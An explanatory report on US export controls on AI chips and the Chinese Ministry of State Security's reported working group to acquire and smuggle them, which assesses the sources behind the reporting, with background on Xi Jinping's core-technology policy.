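# China's Ministry of State Security and the effort to obtain advanced AI chips

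## AI chips, US export controls and the Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency. On 21 November 2026, Chris Buckley and Julian E. Barnes of The New York Times reported that the MSS had set up a group to help Chinese firms acquire or smuggle restricted AI chips, and to gather intelligence on the semiconductor industry. Companies use these chips to train and run AI models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones, and since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to send them to China.

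The US government has changed its export controls on AI chips almost every year, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. Nvidia could sell one chip in China without a licence in March 2025 but needed a licence for it in April. A much faster chip, which US officials would almost certainly have refused to license in 2025, became eligible for licence applications in January 2026. Judging a smuggling claim therefore requires knowing which chip was shipped and when.

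### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small arithmetic units working side by side. Engineers first built GPUs for games and graphics, but the design also suits any job that splits into many parts that can run at the same time, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

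During training, developers feed the model data while an algorithm scores its output and adjusts the weights so that the next output scores a little better. This takes an enormous number of repetitions. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues and enforces export controls, said in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that leading developers had raised the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade and were still increasing it severalfold each year.

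A single chip would take far too long to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size at which BIS proposed in 2025 to start controlling the finished model's weights. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 policy, performs at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so one H200 would need about 1,600 years. Ten thousand of them, perfectly synchronised and at full speed, would need about 58 days, but real clusters run well below full speed. In June 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s in its Colossus fleet, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a critical study of the proposed sales by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

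Running a finished model, called inference, places different demands on a chip than training does. The chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so memory bandwidth, the speed of the link between processor and memory, often matters more than arithmetic speed. A chip can therefore be poor at training but quite good at inference, as was the H20, which caused most of the trouble in 2025.

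Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's supply most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of figures from the research group Epoch AI. Google and Amazon use their chips largely in their own data centres, while Nvidia sells to outside buyers in large volumes, so its chips are the easiest for a middleman to buy and resell. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI's tabulation of the company's accounts. The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, has become a unit for measuring computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s.

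The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* recorded that the next generation, Blackwell, has largely displaced them in new sales. Chinese buyers can choose Huawei's Ascend chips instead, but IFP calculated in December 2025 that the H200 had about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the best of these, the Ascend 910C. Huawei's software also malfunctions more often, especially in large clusters. Chinese developers trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips.

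### How an export control works

An export control forbids sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or users without a government licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list and gives each entry a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, so the controls also cover a buyer who orders servers instead of loose chips.

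Whether an exporter needs a licence depends first on where the goods are going. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement can also depend on who will receive the goods (the end user) and what they will be used for (the end use). BIS names some firms and institutions on an Entity List, and an exporter may need a licence to send them goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. A chip too slow to be on the control list may still need a licence if the exporter knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer.

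The exporter then applies, and BIS reviews the application with other departments. The outcome depends largely on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh the particular transaction, and under a "presumption of approval" they normally approve it. The exporter needs a licence under all three policies. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, as it did in January 2026, without taking any chips off the list.

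American controls also apply outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and BIS claims authority over them through the "foreign direct product rule", which covers foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, software or tools. The regulations apply to reexports from one foreign country to another and to transfers between users inside a country. If a Malaysian trader sends a controlled Nvidia server to Shenzhen without a licence, the trader breaks American law, even if the server was never in the United States. Officials call this "diversion", which means sending controlled goods to a country or user other than the one declared. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

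### Total processing performance

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS needs a number. It settled on total processing performance (TPP), which it defined in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. It is multiplied by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed printed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels that advantage. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

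Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (Nvidia, 2023). A footnote marks this figure "With sparsity", meaning it assumes the chip skips zeros in specially arranged data. BIS counts only "dense" operations, which don't use that technique, so the relevant figure is half as large, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the 8-bit length gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figure on the same sheet gives the same TPP.

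It is easy to forget to halve a sparse performance figure before comparing it with a dense one. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) credited the H200 with 13 times the computing performance of the H20 because it divided a sparse figure by a dense one. The ratio is 6.7 when both figures are measured the same way, which is consistent with the "over six times" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

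The table uses dense speeds per processor from IFP.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (Hopper, made for China) | 296 | 8 | 2,368 |
| H200 (Hopper) | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 |

In the 2023 rule, BIS put any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more in its top tier. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualified if its "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could have offered small, efficient chips that each fell under the limit, and customers could have combined them. A lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below this lower tier. Its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, and its density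 is 2.9, based on a chip area of about 814 square millimetres.

IFP objected that TPP treats operations on 4-bit and 8-bit numbers as comparable, when developers in late 2025 still did hardly any training in pure 4-bit arithmetic. A GB300 equals 3.8 H200s by TPP, but only about 2.5 at 8 bits, the precision developers were using for training. TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, so the H20 could pass every test and still be useful for inference.

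### The controls from October 2022 to summer 2026

BIS began in the summer of 2022 by restricting particular companies' chips. On 7 October it announced general rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. The rules also covered goods for Chinese supercomputers, machines for making advanced chips, and the help Americans could give to certain Chinese chip factories. BIS justified the rules by citing the use of such chips in weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who then ran the bureau, said he wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services", which include the MSS.

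The 2022 test covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia avoided the controls by slowing the link between chips without reducing arithmetic speed, and sold the result in China as the H800. In October 2023, BIS replaced the link speed criterion with performance density, as National Law Review explained, and the H800 became a controlled chip.

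The same rule also covered Chinese companies abroad. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send these chips anywhere if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule also tightened controls on shipments to a further set of countries, including the Gulf states, though BIS told exporters to expect approval for those shipments. BIS accepted advance notice instead of a licence for some chips near the limit.

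In comments on the 2022 rule, businesses had complained that only a handful of specialists could understand it. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese products would replace American ones. BIS simplified the chip entry but defended having acted fast the year before, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

In October 2024 BIS eased exports by creating a standing authorisation under which vetted data centres outside the D:5 countries could receive chips without an application for each shipment. In December it tightened controls, extending them to high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip) and to more chipmaking equipment and design software. The December controls affected what Chinese firms could build more than what they could buy from Nvidia.

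In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had previously worked on the view that even small numbers of advanced chips were dangerous in the wrong country. It now turned to large clusters everywhere else, citing reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement. The rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement, with exceptions. Companies from 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could keep buying more or less freely once they had certified that they would follow the conditions. China and the other D:5 countries stayed under the existing strict rules. The remaining countries got a national allocation for 2025 to 2027, an exemption for small orders, and a route to larger quantities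 for data centres that accepted security conditions. BIS also proposed, for the first time, to control the weights of the most advanced closed models.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Framework. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the new under secretary, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department promised a formal notice and a replacement, but the rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. The November 2026 rule on remote access formally rescinded it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

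Nvidia made about 1.46 million H20 chips in 2024 and 2025, by IFP's estimate. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it would need a licence to send them to China, basing the requirement on memory and link speed, which TPP does not measure. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. US officials then approved only limited quantities. By that autumn Chinese regulators had barred imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another cut-down Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives.

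In November 2025 President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China with roughly half the performance of the flagship. In December he approved sales of the H200, subject to a 25% surcharge. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found that the performance gap implied by the controls would shrink from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54, which is consistent with the best permitted chip changing from the H20 to the H200.

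BIS wrote the decision into the regulations on 15 January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, BIS reviews applications to send chips to China and Macau case by case, rather than with a presumption of denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, while current Blackwell chips meet neither.

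BIS attached a long list of conditions:

- The total processing power of a given chip model shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers.
- The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and no stake in the deal, must test samples from every shipment on American soil.
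- The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must name any intended remote users in China and seven other places, or with a parent company there. Military and intelligence users may not have access, even over a network.

Under the last condition, a Chinese buyer must in effect promise to keep its own country's intelligence services off the machines. BIS said it would routinely check the accuracy of what applicants certify. It expected about 100 more applications a year.

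This was a large concession. A year earlier, in January 2025, BIS had written that even small quantities of advanced chips posed significant risks in the hands of certain countries and users. Now it was prepared to consider H200 exports of up to half the American volume. By IFP's count, Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, were still the main processors in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025. But the concession covered only exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. BIS kept a presumption of denial for reexports from third countries and for sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere, such as in Singapore.

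By then exporters were no longer sure whether the Singapore subsidiary needed a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule had merged the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies, which covered the most powerful chips, into the worldwide licence requirement in a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, it was unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added to the uncertainty by finding that BIS had never given Congress the required notice before putting its non-enforcement policy into effect, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

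BIS responded on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), stating that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is located. In June the bureau added, in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), that the requirement covers computers containing these chips.

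The guidance did not formally change the rules, but it indicated that anyone who had sold to a Chinese subsidiary abroad in the previous year, on the theory that the requirement had lapsed, had probably broken the law. It referred those sellers to the procedure for voluntary disclosure. BIS did not order anyone to switch machines off, and "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice. Baker McKenzie pointed out that BIS did not define the term.

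### The Ministry of State Security

The MSS dates from 1983, when the Chinese leadership merged the Communist Party's Central Investigation Department, which had spied abroad, with the counter-intelligence branch of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. It therefore combines work that the United States divides between the CIA and the FBI. Its officers recruit agents and collect secrets overseas, including technological ones, and hunt foreign spies at home, where they can make arrests. They also watch for threats to the party's rule. The ministry has its headquarters in Beijing and a network of provincial departments and city bureaus below it, such as those in Jiangsu and Shanghai. Some of these offices run their own operations against foreign targets. Chen Yixin has headed the ministry since late 2022.

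## What the November 2026 report says and who its sources are

Buckley and Barnes reported that the MSS had spent at least two years secretly helping Chinese companies obtain advanced AI chips, through a working group that Chen Yixin created and that reports to him. They published the November report on a Saturday, and by the following Monday other outlets had summarised it in English, Chinese and Turkish. Faisal (2026), in *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign*, a summary for the technology site Paktechstan, described Buckley and Barnes's sources as serving and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, and noted that the details were new. None of the summaries names the officials.

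The summaries all draw on the same article, so their agreement on most points only helps to establish what Buckley and Barnes wrote. Nagaland Post's *China’s spy agency made AI chips priority* (2026) and Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) reprint the same dispatch from the Press Trust of India (PTI), a news agency. *NYT*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, attributes the story to "sector officials", which would suggest people in the chip business. That phrase is probably just imprecise, because PTI, Faisal and 陳's *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (2026), a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, all attribute it to security and intelligence officials.

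The table shows who stands behind each of the main claims.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The MSS has run a secret effort to obtain advanced chips for at least two years | Unnamed officials |
| Chen created a working group to lead the effort, and it reports directly to him | Unnamed officials |
| The group helps Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into China | Unnamed officials |
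| The group collects intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains | Unnamed officials |
| The group supports "counter-blockade" work | Unnamed officials for the group's role; Chen's published articles for the ministry's general commitment to such work |
| The MSS has made AI competition with the United States a long-term, top priority | Alex Joske, a named analyst, interpreting Chen's public signals |

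### The secret effort and the working group

An effort that has lasted "at least two years" began no later than November 2024. The summaries don't say when the working group was created. If Chen created it as minister, he did so no earlier than his appointment in late 2022, and possibly well after the effort began. He could have set it up to take over work that other parts of the ministry had already started.

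It is also unclear whether the "working group" is a permanent unit with its own officers or a committee of people from several departments who meet occasionally. The reporting line is consistent with either, though it suggests that Chen wanted to follow the work himself. A group that answers to the minister would also find it easier to get the ministry's provincial and city offices to cooperate than one inside a single bureau would.

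Faisal attributed the reporting line to "multiple foreign officials", and no summary gives a more exact number. These officials may not be independent witnesses. Friendly intelligence services share reports, so three officials in three capitals could be repeating the contents of one intercepted message. The summaries don't show how the officials learned of the group, or which claims came from serving officials and which from former ones. That difference matters because the effort is supposedly still going on, and former officials may not know what has happened since they left office.

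Some of the officials also had a stake in the story. The US government was tightening its controls at the time, and its rule on remote access to chips took effect two days before the article appeared. Such rules are easier to defend when a foreign intelligence service is reported to be behind the smuggling. The officials may still be right, and almost anyone outside China with access to secrets about the MSS will have a similar stake, but this is a reason to want independent evidence.

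### Helping companies acquire and smuggle chips

The summaries describe the first task slightly differently. PTI and Faisal write that the group helps companies "acquire and smuggle" advanced chips. 陳 of Newtalk writes that it helps them acquire and even smuggle chips, which treats smuggling as the extreme end of a wider range of help. Another Taiwanese report, *中共國安部追AI晶片 美查走私鏈* (范, 2026), describes the group without the word "smuggle", as helping companies get past export restrictions and obtain controlled chips.

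Chinese companies could legally buy some Nvidia chips, such as the H20, for part of this period, so acquiring a chip didn't necessarily break American law. The Chinese authorities also didn't want every Nvidia chip they could get, since they barred the H20 themselves while the reported effort was under way. The officials may have meant only the faster chips that companies could not buy openly, but the summaries don't show how much of the ministry's help went to illegal purchases.

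"Helping" is just as broad, and none of the summaries specifies which kind of help the officials had in mind. An intelligence service could provide a smuggler with a front company, tell a buyer which resellers ask few questions, or ask Chinese customs officers to let a consignment through. Investigators can look for the registration, bank account and directors of a front company in Singapore or Malaysia, but a request to a customs office in Shenzhen might leave no trace outside China.

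This makes it hard to judge how much the ministry added. Traders already have a reason to smuggle chips, because scarce chips sell at high prices, and US prosecutors have brought smuggling cases without alleging that the ministry was involved. The officials' claim that a group helps companies acquire and smuggle chips could mean that the ministry encourages and occasionally assists a trade that would exist anyway, or that it organises shipments that would otherwise not happen.

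### Intelligence on the industry

The second task is less surprising, since the MSS has long collected technological secrets abroad. PTI says the group gathers intelligence on the semiconductor sector and its supply chains, and 范 specifies the global industry. Anadolu says the group studies the supply chains of Chinese companies, which would be a different job, closer to finding out where Chinese firms depend on foreign suppliers. Because the other summaries agree, Anadolu's version is more likely a translation error than a separate claim.

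The two tasks could support each other. Someone trying to get 500 restricted servers into China would want to know which distributors have stock, how closely the manufacturer checks its customers and which transit countries inspect cargo. The same information would be useful to Chinese chipmakers and to officials planning for the next round of American controls. So evidence that the ministry was collecting intelligence would not on its own show that it was smuggling anything, or vice versa.

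### Counter-blockade work and the party commission

"Counter-blockade" is an official Chinese term for work to overcome foreign technology restrictions. It can cover anything from designing a domestic chip to evading a customs check. According to Faisal and Anadolu, the group's assignment was to support this work.

This part of the story doesn't depend on foreign officials, because there is some public evidence for it. Chen wrote in April 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, that China should "deepen the struggle against blockades" and advance AI. He added that the ministry had updated its work priorities this year to include overcoming Western technology restrictions and obtaining key technologies. The passages quoted in the summaries do not mention a working group, chip purchases or smuggling. They show that the minister wanted his agency to have a role in overcoming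 the restrictions, which makes the officials' account more plausible but doesn't confirm its secret parts.

Buckley and Barnes also described the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping created in 2023 and that Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's top leadership, heads. The summaries do not establish that the commission gives orders to Chen's working group. Faisal wrote, in a passage about the ministry's counter-blockade mission, that "the effort" is "coordinated at the party level" by the commission, which makes it sound as if the commission supervises the spies. PTI has nearly the same sentence, but in Nagaland Post it directly follows one about Xi's broader drive for technological self-reliance, so "the effort" there most naturally means that drive. 陳 likewise describes the commission as coordinating ministries, companies and research institutes in general.

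### "A priority" and "top priority"

PTI's headline calls AI chips a "priority" for the ministry, without the word "top". Faisal likewise wrote that the MSS made acquiring advanced semiconductors and gathering intelligence about the industry "a priority", though he also called overcoming Western technology barriers "one of its central missions". According to the caption in Deccan Chronicle, Chen described the campaign against Western restrictions as an "important responsibility" of his agency. Under any of these descriptions, the ministry could have other tasks that rank as high or higher.

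The stronger wording comes from Alex Joske, who studies Chinese intelligence and directs the security practice at the consultancy Garnaut Global. According to Anadolu, Joske told The New York Times that Chen was signalling to both the party leadership and his own agency that the MSS had made AI competition with the United States a top long-term priority. Anadolu published the remark in Turkish, so Joske's exact English words may differ.

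Joske was talking about AI competition, which is much broader than chips and includes models, the researchers who build them and the use of AI in hacking. Anadolu reports that Chen, in his own writing, cited two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of new cybersecurity threats. An agency that put AI competition first might spend most of its effort defending Chinese networks against such models or stealing the methods used to train them, and comparatively little on hardware.

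He was also interpreting what Chen chose to signal. A minister who writes for party leaders has good reason to show that his agency is devoted to their goals, whatever its officers actually do. But Joske said that Chen was also addressing the agency, and its work can come to match such signals. Officers who want promotion will look for work that matches what the minister has called important, and a provincial bureau may start a chip operation because it expects Beijing to approve.

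Unnamed officials say chips are a priority of the MSS, while Joske says AI competition is a top priority. Nobody in these accounts ranks chip acquisition above the ministry's other work. Faisal notes that the MSS has long focused on eliminating threats to Communist Party rule, and there is no sign that acquiring chips has replaced that focus.

The accounts disagree about who made one comment on the MSS's methods. 陳 reports Joske as saying that the MSS is skilled at using business cover and at running agents, some of whom do not know that they are working for it. Anadolu also attributes the comment to Joske, and reports him adding that China sometimes uses front organisations and researchers to learn about foreign AI technology. Faisal attributes the comment about business cover and unwitting agents to officials, but the other two accounts suggest that this is a mistake. The attribution matters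 because a comment from officials might have been based on inside information about the chip effort. Joske's comment describes how the ministry generally operates and does not show that it used those methods to move chips.

### What is missing

The summaries do not give the working group's size or budget, or name any member other than the minister it reports to. They identify no company that the group helped, give no number of chips, and describe no operation in full from order to delivery. Anadolu mentions an undisclosed budget, but it is the party commission's.

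The most specific case in the summaries concerns Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who founded the Singapore company Megaspeed. US officials accuse her of working with the MSS to spy on Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Megaspeed bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, but the accusation as summarized is about spying on a person, and none of the summaries places Alice Huang or her company under Chen's working group.

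Without numbers, it is impossible to say how much the effort matters for AI. If the group had brought 2,000 H100s into China, they would be valuable to a university or a military laboratory, but they would amount to less than 1% of the roughly 230,000 chips in xAI's Colossus fleet in June 2025. With 200,000, a Chinese company could build a training cluster close in size to the leading ones of that year. The officials' statements, as the summaries report them, are consistent with either figure, and with the group having delivered no chips so far.

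### China's response

The MSS did not answer the newspaper's questions about the campaign, according to Faisal. Several summaries include a Chinese denial, "pure fabrication", but it addresses the espionage allegations around Alice Huang, not the working group.

Similarly, a foreign ministry statement of 12 November could not have been a reply to Buckley and Barnes, whose article appeared nine days later, although it would fit as one. Asked about Nvidia, spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's technological progress came from its own innovation and from open cooperation, and that the United States should stop inventing spy stories as a pretext for a technology blockade, according to the Beijing News (新京报) article *外交部：美方应当停止编造所谓的间谍叙事、为实施科技封锁寻找借口* (2026).

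The foreign ministry held a regular briefing on Monday 23 November, two days after publication. A Reuters reporter asked about President Trump's remark that the United States wanted to sell China only relatively backward chips, and whether the two governments were discussing such sales. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China had already made its position on American export controls clear, according to 刘's (2026) Beijing Daily report, *特朗普称只想向中国出售相对落后的芯片，外交部回应*. The newspaper's other highlights were the International Criminal Court, a visit by the Dutch foreign minister and a trade agreement with South-East Asian countries. The report includes only selected exchanges, so a reporter may also have asked about the MSS.

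None of these accounts contains an official Chinese statement about the working group. This is weak evidence either way, because the Chinese government would have no reason to confirm a secret programme and might well ignore a false story about one. A flat denial would not be much more informative.

### What would confirm or weaken the claims

范 points out that the US Justice Department, in its public indictments and press releases, has neither named the MSS as a defendant nor concluded that it directed any chip deal. No court has found that the ministry was involved. The clearest confirmation would be a new indictment connecting the ministry to a particular transaction, with evidence about the apparent buyer, the route through a third country and the final user in China, especially if it led to a conviction after a contested trial, where defence lawyers could challenge that evidence.

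The lack of such a case so far is only weak evidence against the officials' account. To convict a smuggler, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant wilfully exported controlled goods without a licence, but not who encouraged the defendant. Alleging that an intelligence service was involved could also force them to reveal how the US government knows about it. Some smugglers may also be unwitting agents of the kind Joske described. A trader working for an MSS front might believe that the customer was an ordinary data-centre company, in which case the trader's messages would contain nothing about the ministry.

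Other kinds of evidence could come sooner. A government could make the accusation on the record, for example in a sanctions notice that names the group or one of its front companies. Another newspaper could find its own sources, ideally people who had seen different intelligence. An internal Chinese document describing the group's duties would help most in determining whether it mainly buys chips, gathers information or coordinates other offices.

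A correction by The New York Times would immediately weaken the claims, as would an on-the-record statement from a well-placed official that the group had a different purpose. Court cases could also weaken them, but more slowly. If investigators traced several large smuggling networks to their final buyers, and each time found ordinary commercial money and no contact with the MSS, it would be hard to maintain that the ministry organises much of the trade. The more modest claim, that Chen has a group working on the problem and that it sometimes helps, could still be true.

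## Xi Jinping's campaign for core technologies

According to 陳's summary, Buckley and Barnes presented the MSS's chip effort as part of Beijing's wider drive to become self-reliant in technology and narrow the American lead in computing power. Xi Jinping has pressed for self-reliance since soon after he became head of the Communist Party in November 2012. He often uses two terms. "Core technologies" are ones that China must master itself to be secure. A "chokehold" (*qia bozi*, to grab someone by the neck) is a foreign power's ability to cut off a technology that China needs.

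### The speeches from 2013 to 2018

Dated remarks in *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023), a compilation by a Chinese municipal office, show that Xi was already using both terms in 2013. On 4 March 2013 he told a group of scientists that money could not buy core technology, especially for defence. He said everyone had been willing to sell China technology when it was weak, but nobody was now that it had developed. On 21 August, after hearing a report from the science ministry, he called for great efforts in areas "where our necks can be choked" (Chinascope's translation), and said this applied to the military too. Chinascope quoted this remark around the time of the ZTE dispute in 2018, so officials did not first publicise it after the 2022 controls to make Xi look far-sighted.

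These early remarks were mostly not about chips. Xi said he had asked officials to study problems of water, energy and agriculture that August. His note of 20 December 2013 on a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering was more closely related to chips. In it, he named computer operating systems as an example of core information technology, wrote that China soon had to end its dependence on others for some key technologies and equipment, and asked for a strategy with a timetable.

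In his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* on 19 April 2016, Xi called core technology the internet's greatest "vital gate" and foreign control of it "our greatest hidden danger". He said that an internet company that relied on foreign components, however large, had built its house on another person's foundation. He defined core technologies as those that are basic and widely used, those that give China a "trump card", and those that are advanced or disruptive. This definition is broad enough to cover almost anything an official wants to fund. He also suggested an alliance for high-end chips, and admitted that China had spent a fair amount on core technology without clear results.

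Two years later the US government showed that it could halt a Chinese company's business by cutting off its American supplies. On 16 April 2018 the Commerce Department announced a seven-year ban on American sales to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because ZTE had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and change its management.

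Xi spoke at another internet conference on 20 April, four days after the announcement. He called core technologies "important instruments of the state", according to a translated report from the state news agency Xinhua (Zhang and Zhu, *Xi Jinping's April 20 Speech*, 2018). He then visited chip and optical-fibre companies in Wuhan, where he called for "self-reliance" and praised what China had achieved in isolation during the Cold War (DigiChina, *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center*, 2018).

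Xi would probably have spoken about core technologies that week even without the ZTE ban. The conference came two years and a day after the 2016 speech, and the party had just upgraded the body that runs internet policy. The trip to the chip companies is better evidence that he was reacting to the ban.

He was more explicit on 28 May, in a speech to China's leading scientists and engineers. Xi (2021), in *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*, listed high-end chips among the country's bottlenecks and said that foreign control of key technologies "has not fundamentally changed". He said experience had shown that China could not get them by "request, purchase, or begging" (the clearer translation, from CCAS India's *Xi Jinping on Science and Technology*). Chen Yixin repeated this phrase in his April 2026 article. The party published the speech only in March 2021, when the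 government was releasing its previous five-year plan, so remarks Xi made weeks after the ZTE ban reached the public as support for a new programme.

### AI and the plan for 2026 to 2030

In the 2018 speech, Xi listed AI among many promising technologies. On 25 April 2025 he devoted an entire Politburo study session to it. At these sessions, the party's two dozen or so top leaders hear a lecture and Xi then gives them instructions on the subject. This time he told them to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software, and to build an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. That month the Trump administration began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20.

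In October 2025 the party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the five-year plan covering 2026 to 2030. The committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in several fields, and listed integrated circuits first, ahead of machine tools, scientific instruments and basic software. Xi had named machine tools before chips in his 2018 list of bottlenecks. The order proves little by itself, but Chinese officials study it for hints about where money and promotions will go.

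Xi wants to reach these goals through what the party calls the "new whole-nation system", in which the state organises ministries, laboratories and companies to work on a few targets. His model is the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite in the 1960s and 1970s. In his March 2013 remarks, he credited its success to socialism's ability to concentrate resources on big tasks. But the state was the bomb programme's only customer, while chipmakers need to sell to many companies, which can choose a better foreign product if they can get one.

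### The Central Science and Technology Commission

To act on Xi's speeches about core technologies, officials had to choose research projects, assign them to laboratories and fund them. Many ministries and other agencies shared this work, each with its own research plans, as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University explained in Caixin Global's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023). In March 2023, the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission to bring the work under one authority.

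*Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (CSET, 2023), a translation of the official plan by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the commission's formal powers. The commission considers national science strategies and policies, chooses strategic tasks and major research projects, and decides how national laboratories and similar institutions fit together. It also coordinates military and civilian technology. At the same time, the party abolished four older leading groups and told its provincial committees to create their own science bodies. *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023) describes the commission as the highest authority in science policy, reporting directly to the Politburo.

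Chinese ministries have roughly equal rank, so one cannot give orders to another, and earlier coordinating groups often got stuck in negotiations. The party addressed this by making the whole Ministry of Science and Technology the new commission's executive office. Other ministries now see the ministry's instructions as coming from the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's small group of top leaders, according to MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024).

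MacroPolo traced how the commission used this position to gain influence over National Key R&D Projects, a group of research programmes that various agencies run with central government money. Working through the science ministry, the commission got the industry ministry, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering to adopt guidelines that stress the commission's oversight. The transport ministry was drafting similar rules so that its projects would stay eligible for funds. A research institute or company that wants a grant from one of these programmes therefore has to propose work that fits the commission's priorities, though a private firm with plenty of its own money can more easily do without the grant.

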